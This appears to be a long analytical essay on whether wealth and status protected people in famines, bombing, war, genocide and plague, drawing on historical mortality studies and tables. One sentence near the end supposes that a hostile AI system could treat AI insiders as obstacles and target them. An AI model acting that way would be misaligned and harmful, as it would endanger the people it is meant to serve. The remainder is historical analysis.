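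China's famine of 1959–61 shows how confiscation can make it dangerous to live where food grows well. According to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), the famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside. After confiscation, the rural population still had enough food to avoid a severe famine if it had been shared fairly. But death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, a pattern found only in the famine years.

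Meng and colleagues propose that the cause was the way the state collected grain. The state based each region's quota on the harvest it expected, took a larger share from productive regions, and did not lower the quotas when harvests fell short. The table gives an invented example of two villages of the same size. Each needs 120 tons of grain to live on, and each harvest was 20% below what the state expected.

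| | Fertile village | Poor village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 tons | 150 tons |
| State's quota | 160 tons | 20 tons |
| Expected to remain | 140 tons | 130 tons |
| Actual harvest | 240 tons | 120 tons |
| Left after the quota | 80 tons | 100 tons |

The fertile village grows twice what it needs and ends up with less food than the poor one. Together the villages grow 360 tons and need only 240, so there would be no famine if the state reduced its quotas. Good land would have protected a farmer in Bengal, but here it is a disadvantage because the state takes so much of the harvest.

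These figures compare regions, so they cannot show whether local officials and their families ate better than other villagers. Officials had the opportunity, because communes had replaced family kitchens with canteens, and the people who ran a canteen could decide who was fed. But officials also had to meet the quota, and food taken for the state was no longer available for their own families either.

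In Soviet Ukraine in 1932–33, officials seized grain from starving villages and, from January 1933, stopped peasants from leaving to look for food. Mokyr and Ó Gráda describe both this famine and China's as man-made. Townspeople with ration cards had a claim to food that the farmers who grew it lacked. Formerly prosperous peasants were in particular danger because the state treated them as class enemies.

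The German siege of Leningrad, from 1941 to 1944, is the clearest case of a government rationing food by category of person. Bidlack and Lomagin (2012) estimate that close to a million people died. In late November and most of December 1941, manual workers were entitled to 250 grams of bread a day, and office workers, dependants and children to 125. A professor's widow with savings was therefore entitled to half as much bread as a factory worker.

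Twice the bread was a large advantage, but 250 grams was still far too little to live on. A ration card also did not guarantee the bread. According to the historian Sergey Yarov's book on the siege, people queued for hours in extreme cold and sometimes got none. The city's death rate in January and February 1942 was thirty times its peacetime level. If 1.5% of residents died in a normal year, almost 4% would have died in each of those months.

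To survive, most people needed something beyond the official ration, such as a second card or a helpful contact. A friend in the right office could help more than a large sum of money. The historian Alexis Peri studied 125 diaries from the siege, and a review in The New York Review of Books (2018) describes the diarists as struggling to survive against bureaucracy, thieves, neighbours and sometimes their own families.

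Senior party officials probably survived more often than other residents, but the size of their advantage is uncertain. The Communist Party controlled the published number of victims for decades, according to *The Confrontation Between Life and Death*, and counts made during the siege rested on incomplete data. Hass and Lomagin (2021), in *Seeing like a Starving State*, observe that high death rates can weaken a state's authority. Soviet officials therefore had a motive to undercount deaths from hunger, and perhaps to hide differences between ranks.

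The authorities in Calcutta and Leningrad favoured workers because they needed what the workers produced. AI insiders have no automatic right to the same priority under rationing. A government that needed their skills might feed them well, but it could also take their private food stores and give the food to soldiers or engineers.

### When money stops buying food

Even where nobody confiscates food, the rich can go hungry if trade breaks down. In early June 1943, rice cost about 30 rupees a maund in Chandpur in eastern Bengal, 18 in neighbouring Bihar and 6 in Sind, in the west of British India. Merchants would normally have bought rice where it was cheap and sold it in Bengal until the gap shrank to the cost of transport. But other provinces had restricted exports, and the war had disrupted shipping and railways. The government in Delhi planned for Bengal to receive 370,000 tons from the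 rest of India over a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months.

Price controls then drove much of the remaining trade onto the black market. In August 1943 the Bengal government set a maximum rice price of 30 rupees. Many dealers could not obtain rice even at that price, so they closed their shops or sold their stocks without replacing them. This was mostly an inconvenience for rich families, who could still buy rice on the black market for 40 rupees or more. Poor families could not afford black-market rice, and many could not afford the official price either.

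In Leningrad, money became much less useful, and Yarov's book describes people bartering their possessions for food. Someone with a watch or a warm coat might find a buyer, but an apartment or a savings account would have been much harder to exchange for bread. As rations fell, fewer people had any bread to spare. Bengal's rich could get rice from outside their district if they paid enough, while wealthy people in Leningrad could buy only what was already inside the siege lines or what the authorities managed to bring in. A famine after a nuclear war might put whole continents in a position similar to Leningrad's.

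## Did wealth protect civilians from wartime bombing?

Wealth mostly protected civilians who had used it before a raid, because bombing killed people within minutes or hours. A civilian's risk depended on how many bombs fell nearby, how easily the surrounding buildings burned or collapsed, and whether the person had left the city or had a good shelter. Rich people tended to live away from docks and in less crowded streets, and they could pay to leave. In battle, by contrast, officers' rank could put them in more danger.

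The best evidence comes from the Second World War, but it rarely includes the social class of the dead. The medical officer of the London County Council (1944) reported civilian war deaths by borough, age and sex. Researchers therefore have to compare rich and poor districts.

### Rich and poor boroughs in London

The German air force began the Blitz, its main bombing campaign against London, on 7 September 1940. Its first targets were docks and oil installations along the Thames, so the poor districts around them suffered first. *London Blitz* (Bryant, 2021) describes the attack on the Surrey Commercial Docks in Bermondsey, where about 3,000 people lived beside half a million tons of timber. When the timber caught fire, they had to escape along a single road with flames on both sides.

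Heavy bombing soon reached London's richer districts. *The Challenge of London's Homeless*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of Britain's wartime social services, reports that the East End was hit hardest in September, but that the main weight of the bombing moved to central London in October.

The table uses official figures that Bryant reproduces. The first four boroughs were poor and the last four were richer, though all were mixed. Each death rate is the number killed in the Blitz divided by the borough's average population between September 1940 and June 1941.

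| Borough | Bombs per square mile | Killed | Killed per 1,000 residents | Houses destroyed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepney | 442 | 616 | 6.6 | 165 |
| Poplar | 208 | 631 | 9.5 | 111 |
| Bermondsey | 373 | 617 | 11.6 | 100 |
| Bethnal Green | 242 | 270 | 5.1 | 55 |
| Westminster | 329 | 800 | 11.2 | 42 |
| Chelsea | 248 | 376 | 12.5 | 43 |
| Kensington | 155 | 241 | 2.3 | 29 |
| Hampstead | 98 | 141 | 2.3 | 14 |

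The four richer boroughs together lost 5.8 people per 1,000, and the four poorer ones lost 8.0. But the County of London, which covered the inner part of the capital, lost 5.1, so the richer boroughs did slightly worse than average. Kensington and Hampstead were much safer than the East End, but Westminster and Chelsea were about as dangerous as Bermondsey.

Westminster's death rate probably overstates the risk to its residents. The figures seem to count deaths by where the bomb hit, because they include 204 in the City of London, the financial district, which had only about 6,000 residents. Many of the people killed in Westminster may also have lived elsewhere and been there for work or an evening out. In the medical officer's figures for 1940, Bermondsey had the highest rate, at 5.2 per 1,000, and Westminster was not among the top eight boroughs. That would make sense if those figures counted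 people by where they lived.

Chelsea, which came third in the medical officer's list at 4.8 per 1,000, is harder to explain away. Its population was small, so a few direct hits on crowded buildings could have raised its rate a lot. It was also close to the government offices in Westminster, and the medical officer noted that death rates were high near the seat of government as well as around the City.

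Bomb counts can also mislead when they cover only part of the Blitz. Over the whole Blitz, Stepney had about a third more bombs per square mile than Westminster. *Night Attacks on London*, an appendix to the official history of Britain's air defences, gives Westminster 29 high-explosive bombs per 100 acres and Stepney 20, but its count starts on 7 October and so misses the month in which the East End suffered most.

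The safest places were on the edge of the city. Another appendix with the same title lists 239 high-explosive bombs on Orpington, in London's outer south-east, and 146 on Stepney in the month from 7 October. But Orpington was so large that it received one-seventh as many bombs per acre, and it had far fewer people per acre. Titmuss reports in *Arithmetic of Stress* that casualty rates fell steeply even a few miles from the centre. Many clerks and skilled workers could afford a suburban house, so this kind of safety was not limited to the very rich.

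### Why poor districts lost more houses

In a passage reprinted in *Welfare and Wellbeing*, Titmuss claimed that injuries and damage to homes were "not less likely among the rich than the poor". Chelsea's death rate partly supports his claim, but the figures for houses do not. Stepney lost 165 of every 1,000 houses, while Westminster lost 42. Stepney was hit by a third more bombs, which is not enough to explain a fourfold difference.

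Construction and crowding probably explain much of the rest. *Civil and inner city disasters* (Hewitt, 1994) cites official surveys in which losses were greatest in crowded terraces and badly built slums. A bomb that fell in a Hampstead garden might have destroyed several homes if it had fallen in Stepney, and fire could spread easily between the East End's houses and warehouses. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a single house in Westminster could be a large building with many residents.

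Other British cities had a similar pattern. In Birmingham, two-thirds of the 2,241 civilians who died lived in the older, mostly poor neighbourhoods of the Central Ring.

*Neighborhood Effects* (Redding and Sturm, 2024) treats the destruction in London as exogenous, meaning unrelated to the other things that shaped a neighbourhood's fortunes. This is more plausible for two neighbouring streets than for Stepney and Hampstead, because Stepney was next to the docks and Hampstead was not. The study combines records of damage, property values and residents' social class for individual buildings. It examines how neighbourhoods changed after the war and does not measure who died.

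### Who left London

In 1939 more people left Britain's cities privately than with the government's help. The government evacuated about 1.3 million people in England, mainly schoolchildren and mothers with young children. Titmuss estimates in *Voluntary Evacuation on the Outbreak of War* that nearly two million others made their own arrangements.

He reached this figure by comparing populations in the summer of 1939 with a national register taken on 29 September. He allowed for births, deaths and enlistment, subtracted the official evacuees, and added people who had already gone home. One calculation, based on the cities people left, gave 1.8 million. Another, based on the places that received them, gave 1.5 million, or almost 2 million if 40% of private evacuees had returned by late September.

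The government designed its evacuation scheme partly for families who could not arrange their own escape. *Preparations*, an earlier chapter by Titmuss, quotes this as the reason for moving schoolchildren in groups with their teachers. People with money or relatives in the country had more choice. Devon received about 72,000 private evacuees and only 10,440 official ones. Spartacus Educational's *Evacuation in the Second World War* recounts the writer Constantine FitzGibbon's description of taxis and private cars arriving from London full of wealthy strangers who offered his mother "absurd sums" for rooms.

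The two million private evacuees cannot all have been rich, and Titmuss had no record of their incomes. Many presumably stayed with family. But they included large numbers of adult men and older women, whom the official scheme mostly did not cover. Whether these people could leave depended on having savings, a job they could leave or someone to take them in.

Leaving early saved lives only if people stayed away. Heavy bombing of London did not begin until a year after the first evacuation, and 59% of the official evacuees had gone home by January 1940. Private evacuees also returned, but nobody counted them. Some people had already fled to Wales during the Munich crisis of September 1938, when war seemed close but did not come. An AI insider with a house in the country would also have to decide when to go and how long to stay.

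Once the bombing started, the poorest boroughs lost population fastest. Between mid-1938 and the end of May 1941, Stepney's population fell by 65%, Chelsea's by 51%, Kensington's by 43% and Hampstead's by 38%. Many people left Stepney because they had lost their homes. People from other parts of London and from abroad took refuge in Kensington, which may have partly offset a larger departure of its wealthy residents.

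Leaving after the first raids could still protect people. If Stepney had kept its pre-war population and everyone had faced the same death rate as those who stayed, about 1,300 people would have died, more than twice the actual number. The calculation is rough because some of those who left were men in the armed forces and faced other dangers.

People also stayed for reasons other than poverty. On 12 September 1940 the government provided transport for anyone who wanted to leave Silvertown, a poor area hemmed in by docks and rivers, but only about 2,900 people went. Many East Enders had jobs nearby and did not want to move to places with different customs. According to Titmuss's chapter *Evacuation*, those who did look for rooms in safer areas had to compete with workers from new war factories. A family with money would have found rooms more easily.

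Parents with money could also send their children overseas. *Evacuations of civilians in the United Kingdom during the Second World War* reports that around 13,000 children went abroad privately, compared with just over 2,000 under a public scheme. The government cancelled the public scheme after the sinking of the *City of Benares* killed most of the evacuees on board. The sea journey could be more dangerous than staying in Britain.

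### Shelters and rest centres

Most Londoners did not sleep in a shelter during the Blitz. The first shelter census, in early November 1940, found 27% of people in household shelters, 9% in public shelters and 4% in Underground stations. Many household shelters were Andersons, steel huts that had to be half buried in a garden, so families without one could not use them.

The quality of public shelters depended on ground conditions and the local council as well as on wealth. In Bermondsey, the ground limited what the council could build, so it planned to use spaces such as railway arches. Acton, in west London, had about 1,000 flooded Anderson shelters in the spring of 1939. In October 1940, fumes from a damaged cold store at the Surrey Docks forced people out of a nearby shelter during a raid.

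Many East Enders resented the rich for having better shelters. On 14 September 1940 Phil Piratin, a Communist councillor from Stepney, led a group of them into the shelter of the Savoy Hotel, one of the most expensive hotels in London, where they stayed until the all-clear. Their protest is good evidence of anger about unequal shelters, but not of how many lives a better shelter saved.

Money made a more obvious difference to people who survived but lost their homes. Nineteen days after the Blitz began, about 25,000 people were living in the London region's rest centres, which the authorities had equipped for stays of a few hours. In one Stepney school, 200 to 300 people shared ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories, and sewage spread across the floor at night. A rich family could go to a hotel or a second home instead. The government feared that crowding and dirt would cause typhus, which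 had killed many people in the Irish famine, but Britain escaped an epidemic.

### Fire in German cities

The British bombing of Germany was much deadlier because the attackers learned to start fires that defenders could not control. In March 1942 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, argued in his "dehousing paper" that destroying people's homes would break German morale.

Hewitt's evidence suggests that density mattered more directly than class, although critics have described the campaign as an attack on the working class. Bombs fell almost at random across areas as large as whole districts, so crews aimed at the most densely built areas, where a bomb was most likely to hit something and fires would spread. Residents there were often poor, and their risk was the same whether or not the planners had chosen them for that reason.

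Air photographs from March 1944 show that in 26 of 28 German cities, a larger share of houses was uninhabitable in the centre than in the suburbs. In Hamburg the share was 77% in the centre and 19% in the suburbs, and in Cologne it was 58% and 10%. In Berlin, the spacious outer districts of Spandau, Reinickendorf and Zehlendorf were damaged least, even though they contained the most important war industries.

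Hamburg has the most detailed death figures. Allied aircraft attacked it 213 times, but three raids in July 1943 caused more than 90% of the deaths. Most of those victims died on the night of 27–28 July, when many fires merged into a firestorm, a fire so intense that it draws in powerful winds. People in cellars could die from heat and poisonous gases even if no bomb hit their building.

The worst-hit district was Hammerbrook, a crowded working-class area. The raids killed 7,571 women and 4,410 men there, or about 33% of the women and 20% of the men. Hammerbrook's overall death rate was about 27%, the same as that of the English tenants-in-chief in the Black Death. In the larger central district of Hamburg-Mitte, the rate was about 6%.

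Housing records from Hamburg provide a more direct comparison than district averages. Bombing damaged 53% of flats and 31% of single-family houses. About 53% of the damaged flats and 46% of the damaged houses were beyond repair, so the city lost 28% of its flats and 14% of its single-family houses. A family in a single-family house was therefore half as likely to lose its home as a family in a flat, though the figures do not separate large, expensive flats from small, cheap ones.

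People in prosperous districts could still be hit hard. The large attacks on Berlin came from the west, so parts of Steglitz and Wilmersdorf suffered more than the more crowded Prenzlauer Berg. Charlottenburg, which had many prosperous streets, lost 1,621 people, almost as many as Kreuzberg, the district with the most deaths. These are totals, so they do not show which of the two had the higher death rate.

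Wealth also gave less protection in smaller cities. The February 1945 raid on Dresden destroyed 84% of the inner city but only 6% of the suburbs. In the much smaller Darmstadt, the September 1944 raid destroyed 82% of the inner city and 33% of the suburbs. One middle-class woman there said the night had made everyone beggars. Hewitt includes Darmstadt among the old towns where many officials and better-off people suffered badly.

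Hamburg's surviving rich also lost some of their space, because people from the ruined districts moved into homes in the outer districts. Within two months, the average number of people per room rose from 0.73 to 0.97.

### Tokyo in March 1945

The firebombing of Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March 1945 was the deadliest conventional air raid of the war. Hewitt estimates that it killed more than 130,000 people, but most estimates are nearer 100,000. The fire burned 38 square kilometres of the city's most crowded wards, on low ground along the Sumida River where poor people had long lived.

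These inner wards covered 7% of Tokyo and held just over a quarter of its population, but 90% of the city's air-raid deaths occurred there. People elsewhere in the city therefore died at roughly 0.13 times the citywide average rate, a much larger advantage than any in London. But many of them were not rich, so this figure measures the benefit of living in a less crowded area rather than the benefit of wealth.

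Two later raids show how much it mattered whether people had left. On 23 and 25 May 1945, American bombers burned another 57.5 square kilometres of Tokyo, half as much again as in March, but killed only 3,400 people. Even at a toll of 100,000, the March raid killed more than 40 times as many people per square kilometre burned. Differences in crowding and in the speed of the fires may explain part of this gap, but a huge number of people had also fled. In Honjo, the most populous inner ward, the population fell by 95%.

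### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The atomic bombs of August 1945 left people almost no time to use their wealth. Blast, heat and radiation reached them within seconds, and survival depended largely on their distance from the explosion and what shielded them from it. Hewitt gives about 110,000 immediate deaths in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki. The bombs destroyed 10 square kilometres of Hiroshima and 5 of Nagasaki, so they killed at least three times as many people per square kilometre destroyed as the March raid on Tokyo.

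Differences between the death rates of husbands and wives show how much survival in Hiroshima depended on where people were when the atomic bomb fell. In the inner city, wives had a higher death rate than their husbands, but farther out, husbands had the higher rate. Women who lived in the centre were more likely to be at home, while men who lived on the outskirts might have travelled in to work. A house on the edge of the city would not have protected a rich man if he was at work in the centre.

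Money could still have helped families who had left for the countryside before the attack, or survivors who needed somewhere to go afterwards. The casualty figures group people only by sex, age and distance from the centre, so they do not show whether richer survivors lived longer. Medical care would have been hard to buy in any bombed city, because the better hospitals were usually in the inner districts that the attacks destroyed.

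## When has high status made death more likely?

High status has raised the risk of death in two main ways. Some ranks carried dangerous duties, such as leading men into battle, and some enemies sought out high-ranking people to kill. A person can sometimes refuse or delegate a duty, but it is harder to stop being a target.

### Nobles in battle

To find out how many European noblemen died in battle, Cummins went back to the family trees he had used to study plague. They rarely record how a person died, but they give an exact day of death for 76,403 adults. If many nobles died on the same day, the likely reason was a battle.

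Some people die on the same day by chance, so Cummins classed deaths on a shared date as violent only if the chance of such a coincidence was below 50%. *Longevity and the Rise of the West* (Cummins, 2014), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a year with 30 recorded deaths. If they fall at random, there is a 70% chance that two people share a date but only about a 3% chance that three do, so three deaths on one day would count as violent but two would not. The biggest clusters were almost certainly battle deaths. Of the 148 exactly dated deaths in 1513, 88 fell on 9 September, the day of the battle of Flodden. In 1415, 83 of 154 fell on the day of Agincourt.

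By this measure, about 30% of noble men died in battle before 1550, and less than 5% afterwards. The 50% threshold is loose enough to count some deaths as violent by coincidence. In a year with only 20 recorded deaths, any two on the same date would count as violent, and about one death in twenty would share a date by chance. Such coincidences could explain only a small part of the 30%. The results for women also support the measure, because it classed far fewer of their deaths as violent and their rate did not change over time.

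A more serious problem is that the method uses only people with exact dates of death. The date of Agincourt is well known, so a nobleman who died there may be more likely to have an exact date than one who died in bed. This would make the 30% too high, and some of the later fall could come from better records of peaceful deaths. The method also misses men who died alone in a skirmish or from their wounds a week later, which would make the 30% too low. An older study of English ducal families found a similar decline, which makes this one more credible.

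Nobles kept going to war after 1550, but princes came to rely on artillery, infantry and large standing armies, and noblemen became officers who could lead from the rear. Cummins estimates that the fall in battle deaths added two years to the average adult lifespan of noble men. He has no matching figures for commoners, so his data cannot show how nobles' risk of dying in battle compared with theirs. But most peasants probably spent much less of their lives fighting than nobles did.

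Kings and emperors also died two to three years younger than untitled members of noble families, even after adjustment for violent deaths. Barons and knights lived almost four years longer than the untitled members. Survivorship bias may explain part of the barons' advantage, because a son who died before his father never inherited the title.

### British officers in the First World War

In the trenches of 1914–18, junior officers again had to lead from the front. Roads to the Great War's *Did British Upper Class Get Off Lightly* (2018), which summarises a BBC article, reports that 17% of the British Army's officers died, about 1.4 times the 12% rate among its ordinary soldiers. Eton, Britain's best-known private school, lost more than 1,000 former pupils, 20% of those who served.

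Most of the dead were still working class. 1914-1918-online's *Bereavement and Mourning (Great Britain)* cites the historian Jay Winter's estimate that 722,785 British servicemen died, and says that twenty men from the lower ranks died for every officer who did. That implies about 34,000 officers died. If the death rates of 17% for officers and 12% for the lower ranks applied to everyone who served, officers were about 3.4% of those who served and 4.8% of the dead.

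*British and Commonwealth Historiography of World War I* describes a wider gap, with officer casualties twice as high as those of other ranks. Casualties normally include the wounded as well as the dead, so both comparisons may be right.

*Jay M. Winter, Cambridge University, on Vera Brittain* explains that trench warfare exposed officers to more danger than the men they led. Junior officers were supposed to go over the top first to set an example. The army chose most of them from the middle and upper classes, so those families lost a disproportionate number of sons. Among ordinary soldiers, men from better-off backgrounds were not more likely to be killed or wounded, which suggests that the extra danger came from the officer's job.

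Army medical examinations widened the gap in death rates between classes, because middle- and upper-class men were healthier and passed more often. The good health that would have protected them in an epidemic made them more likely to be sent to the trenches. Suppose that 80% of upper-class men of military age served as officers and 17% of those died, while 60% of working-class men of military age served as soldiers and 12% of those died. Among men who served, the upper-class men would have been 1.4 times as likely to die. Among all men of military age, the war would have killed 13.6% of the upper class and 7.2% of the working class, a ratio of 1.9.

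University men also tended to join early. According to the University of Oxford's *Corpus and the Great War*, a committee at Oxford processed 2,000 applicants for military service in less than two months. Men who enlisted in 1914 were at risk for longer than men who waited for conscription.

Political connections did not keep elite sons out of danger in the First World War. Herbert Asquith, the prime minister, lost his son Raymond, and Andrew Bonar Law, a later prime minister, lost two sons. Young junior officers were in the most danger, while the older men who owned the family's money and ran the government were mostly safe at home. AI insiders could face similarly unequal risks. If a government ordered an AI company to keep its data centres running during a war, the engineers might have to stay near a target, while the investors could leave.

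### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a radical communist movement, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. They emptied the major cities by force and put the population to work on collective farms. In *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, the demographer Heuveline estimates that political events killed more than two million Cambodians during the 1970s, out of fewer than eight million.

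Historians had long believed that the Khmer Rouge singled out educated and urban people, but they relied mostly on survivors' accounts. *The Long-Term Legacy of the Khmer Rouge Period in Cambodia* (de Walque, 2004) tested this claim with a national survey from 2000. Interviewers had asked 15,557 women aged 15 to 49 about all 78,852 of their brothers and sisters, including when each was born and, for those who had died, when.

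The survey did not record the siblings' own jobs or schooling, so de Walque classified them by their sister's background. She counted as urban if she had grown up in a town, and as educated if she had attended secondary school before the Khmer Rouge closed such schools in 1975. Few Cambodian girls attended secondary school, so attendance is a good sign of a high-status family. The table gives the share of siblings who died between 1975 and 1979.

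| Family background | Brothers | Sisters | All siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.9% |
| Urban | 18.5% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Sister without secondary education | 14.7% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Sister with secondary education | 25.5% | 8.0% | 16.4% |

Men with an educated sister died at 1.7 times the rate of other men. Women with an educated sister had only slightly higher mortality than other women, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among urban families, 22.3% of people with an educated sister died, compared with 14.5% of the rest. The gap among rural families was small and could have been due to chance.

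The ages of those who died help to distinguish killing from hardship as causes of death. The education gap appeared only among adults, which fits a policy of executing educated men. The urban gap appeared at all ages, including among small children. De Walque suggests that this was because the forced evacuation of the cities exposed whole families to hunger and disease in unfamiliar places. The evacuation affected poor townspeople too, so the urban figures are weaker evidence about status than the education figures.

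In most developing countries, people in towns and educated people live longer. Among Cambodian babies born in the early 1980s, 93.5% of those born in towns survived their first year, compared with 89.6% of those born in the countryside. Among babies born between 1975 and 1979, there was no significant difference. So the Khmer Rouge period reversed the usual advantage of educated adults, but only removed that of infants born in towns.

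The survey has a strong survivorship bias, because a family that died out completely had no sister left to interview. For people born between 1940 and 1969, the siblings' death rates accounted for only 28 to 65% of the deaths in population estimates, depending on age and sex. De Walque therefore does not estimate the total number of deaths. He argues that the true gaps between groups were probably wider than the survey shows, since the families in most danger were the most likely to be missing from it.

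Emigration could have caused an error in the other direction. If many educated families fled abroad, survived and never returned, the survey would exaggerate the danger for educated Cambodians as a whole. Among siblings of the 130 women who had moved back from abroad, 5.1% died between 1975 and 1979, about half the usual rate. But the survey did not record when these women had left, or whether their families had money.

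An earlier study by Marek Sliwinski found that army officers, policemen, managers and clergy were at very high risk of death. His interviewees were refugees and residents of the Phnom Penh area, not a representative sample, so his exact rates are less reliable than de Walque's. The occupations are still informative, because managers and clergy posed no military threat to the new government.

In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, people from urban or educated families were also more likely to die. But political violence does not always put educated people in more danger. In Sierra Leone's civil war, researchers found no link between education and the risk of becoming a victim.

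### The Jews of Amsterdam

The Nazis aimed to kill Jews of every class, so their persecution shows whether money helps people who are hunted for a reason other than wealth. *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017) uses a list of about 77,000 Jewish residents of Amsterdam that the occupation authorities compiled in 1941. The list recorded each person's occupation, marital status, religion and place of birth. Tammes matched the residents to lists of victims by name and date of birth, and found that about 75% had died as a result of the persecution.

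Tammes then estimated how each characteristic affected the chance of survival. His reference case is a Dutch-born Jewish woman aged 15 to 30 who had no job, belonged to the main Jewish congregation and was married to another Jew. Each row of the table shows the effect of changing one of her characteristics.

| Characteristic | Estimated chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Higher manager or professional | 36.9% |
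| Lower manager, clerk or sales worker | 26.7% |
| No job (the reference case) | 24.4% |
| Skilled worker or foreman | 15.2% |
| Unskilled worker | 13.0% |
| No religious affiliation | 48.9% |
| Convert, nearly always to Christianity | 66.2% |
| Married to a non-Jew | 63.3% |

Among Jews in Amsterdam, people in the highest class were 2.8 times as likely to survive as unskilled workers. The advantage looks smaller when measured by deaths. On these estimates, about 63% of the highest class died, compared with 87% of unskilled workers, a relative risk of 0.73. Wealthy Jews in the city were still far more likely to die than poor non-Jews.

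Ties to non-Jews mattered more than class. The occupation authorities exempted many Jews with non-Jewish spouses from deportation, and non-Jewish relatives and friends could offer a place to hide. Wealth may also have helped, by paying for a hiding place or helping people meet non-Jews who could hide them. Tammes adjusted for religion and marriage, so the table may understate the total advantage of class.

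Tammes counted people as survivors if he could not find them on a list of victims, so a victim he failed to match could be miscounted as a survivor. He could confirm only about 3,100 of nearly 19,000 from lists of survivors. But the proportion he could confirm did not differ by class, so there is no sign that failed matches created the class gap.

Smaller studies of the Dutch city of Groningen and the province of Utrecht also found better survival in the highest classes. A study of about 700 Jews caught in hiding in Amsterdam found no excess of wealthy people among them, which seems to conflict with these results. But its author assumed that groups who hid more often would also be caught more often. If wealthy people had safer hiding places, they could have hidden more often without being caught more often.

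Family ties could make hiding harder. Adults who were widowed, divorced or unmarried had a 31.7% chance of survival, compared with 24.4% for otherwise similar married adults and children. Few hosts could take a whole family, and some families chose to be deported together rather than hide separately. Immigrants had a 33.8% chance, higher than that of Dutch-born Jews. Many had come from Germany, and Tammes suggests that they understood the Nazis' intentions better and were more willing to hide or flee.

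### Leaving Nazi Germany

The German government allowed Jews to emigrate until 1941, so they had several years to leave before the deportations. About 503,000 Jews lived in Germany when Hitler took power in 1933, and more than two-thirds were still there at the end of 1938. *The Refugee's Dilemma* (Buggle, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) used a register that the German Federal Archives compiled from more than 1,000 sources to study who left.

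The register does not record income, wealth or education, so it cannot show whether rich people left sooner. Buggle and colleagues think wealth probably made leaving easier in some ways and harder in others. It paid for travel and a new start, but the government imposed heavy taxes on people who left, so those with more property had more to lose. A scientist or entrepreneur could work in another country more easily than a lawyer who knew only German law. A business owner also had to find a buyer, which must have been difficult when many other Jewish owners were selling too.

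Social ties could speed up or delay departure. To measure their influence, Buggle and colleagues looked at people who were born in the same town at about the same time but later lived in different cities. Such people probably knew one another but did not face the same local conditions. A one-standard-deviation increase in emigration among these contacts raised a person's chance of leaving in a given year by 1.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the average. Emigrants could help friends find work and housing abroad, and their departure left those who remained with fewer customers and companions. Someone whose friends all stayed therefore had less reason to go.

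Buggle and colleagues conclude that barriers to entering and working in other countries did more to keep Jews in Germany than underestimating the danger, an explanation many historians have considered. In their model, if destination countries had lifted restrictions on refugees' work after Germany's anti-Jewish Nuremberg Laws of 1935, emigration would have risen by 12 to 20% and deaths from the deportations would have fallen by 6 to 10%. These are simulations, but they show why foresight and money might not have been enough for a family without a country that would admit it.

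Early departure may have been the most valuable thing wealth could buy, but nobody has measured its effect by class. Wealth also had other benefits, since the highest class survived more often even among the people on the Amsterdam list, who were still in the city in 1941. The list omits wealthy people who had left before then, so the full advantage of wealth could have been larger.

### Indifferent and directed threats

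Whether status helps or harms depends largely on whether a threat targets people because of their rank. A virus, a food shortage or a firestorm endangers people of every rank, and those with money can try to avoid it. The Khmer Rouge targeted educated men, so schooling that would normally have lengthened a man's life made him more likely to die. The Nazis targeted people of Jewish ancestry, so wealthy Jews were targets but could still use their money to improve their chances. Bullets kill people of any rank, but British officers' duties exposed them to more gunfire.

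One catastrophe can include both kinds of threat, and a fairly small number of targeted killings can cancel a large survival advantage. Suppose hunger and disease kill 20% of a population but only 10% of the rich. Political killings take another 1% of the population, but the rich are ten times as likely as the average person to be victims, so they lose another 10%. In total, about 20% of the rich die, compared with about 21% of the population. Food stores and a remote house would have helped protect the rich from hunger and disease, which caused most of the country's deaths, but their overall risk of dying would still have been almost the same as everyone else's.

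AI insiders might expect their money to help against a threat that doesn't single people out, such as a pandemic. But they could be in more danger than other people if survivors blamed them for a disaster, or if a hostile AI system or a group seizing power treated them as obstacles. Many of them are well known, and they could become targets even if unarmed, as the managers of Phnom Penh did.

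## Does the protection hold when a large share of the population dies?

Wealth could protect people in a mild disaster and fail in a severe one. A disaster that kills half a country's people leaves fewer safe places to go, and the people who grow food, nurse the sick or guard houses may die or stop working. If wealth does protect less as disasters get worse, the top group's relative risk of death should move towards 1 as overall mortality rises.

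The table compares figures from different events, ordered by overall mortality where that figure is available. It also includes the plagues of Venice in 1630 and Genoa in 1656–57. *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the Pre-Industrial World* (Alfani and Murphy, 2017) gives the losses of the ruling councils in both. An empty cell means there is no usable figure.

| Event | Overall mortality | Mortality of the top group | Relative risk | Quality of the evidence |
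|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, England | 0.12% a year | 0.08% a year (least deprived fifth of areas) | 0.68 | Good, but for a very broad group |
| Influenza, Kristiania, 1918 | about 0.5% | 0.4% (Frogner parish) | 0.75 | Good records, few deaths |
| Blitz, County of London | 0.5% | 0.6% (four richer boroughs) | 1.1 | Weak, since many victims may have lived elsewhere |
| Famine, Bengal, 1943–44 | 3–5% | | | No count by class |
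| British Army, 1914–18 | 12% | 17% (officers) | 1.4 | Good, but only for men who served |
| Famine, Ireland | 12.5% | 4–5% (the better-off) | below 0.4 | Weak, a calculation and not a count |
| Cambodia, men, 1975–79 | 15% | 26% (men with an educated sister) | 1.7 | National survey that misses extinct families |
| Plague, Dijon, 1400 | 16% | 16% (top tenth of taxpayers) | 1.0 | Individual records, small top group |
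| Plague, Carmagnola, 1630 | 24% | | | Class known only for hospital patients |
| Plague, Eyam, 1665–66 | 37% | 26% (taxed households) | 0.7 | Individual records from one village |
| Plague, Venice, 1630 | 40% | 17–20% (Great Council) | 0.4–0.5 | Weak, compares a city council with a whole state |
| Plague, England, 1348–49 | about 50% | 27% (tenants-in-chief) | 0.54 | Fairly good for landowners, rougher for villagers |
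| Persecution of Amsterdam's Jews | 75% | 63% (highest class) | 0.84 | Individual records, modelled top figure |
| Plague, Genoa, 1656–57 | | 40% (ruling councils) | | No matching rate for the city |

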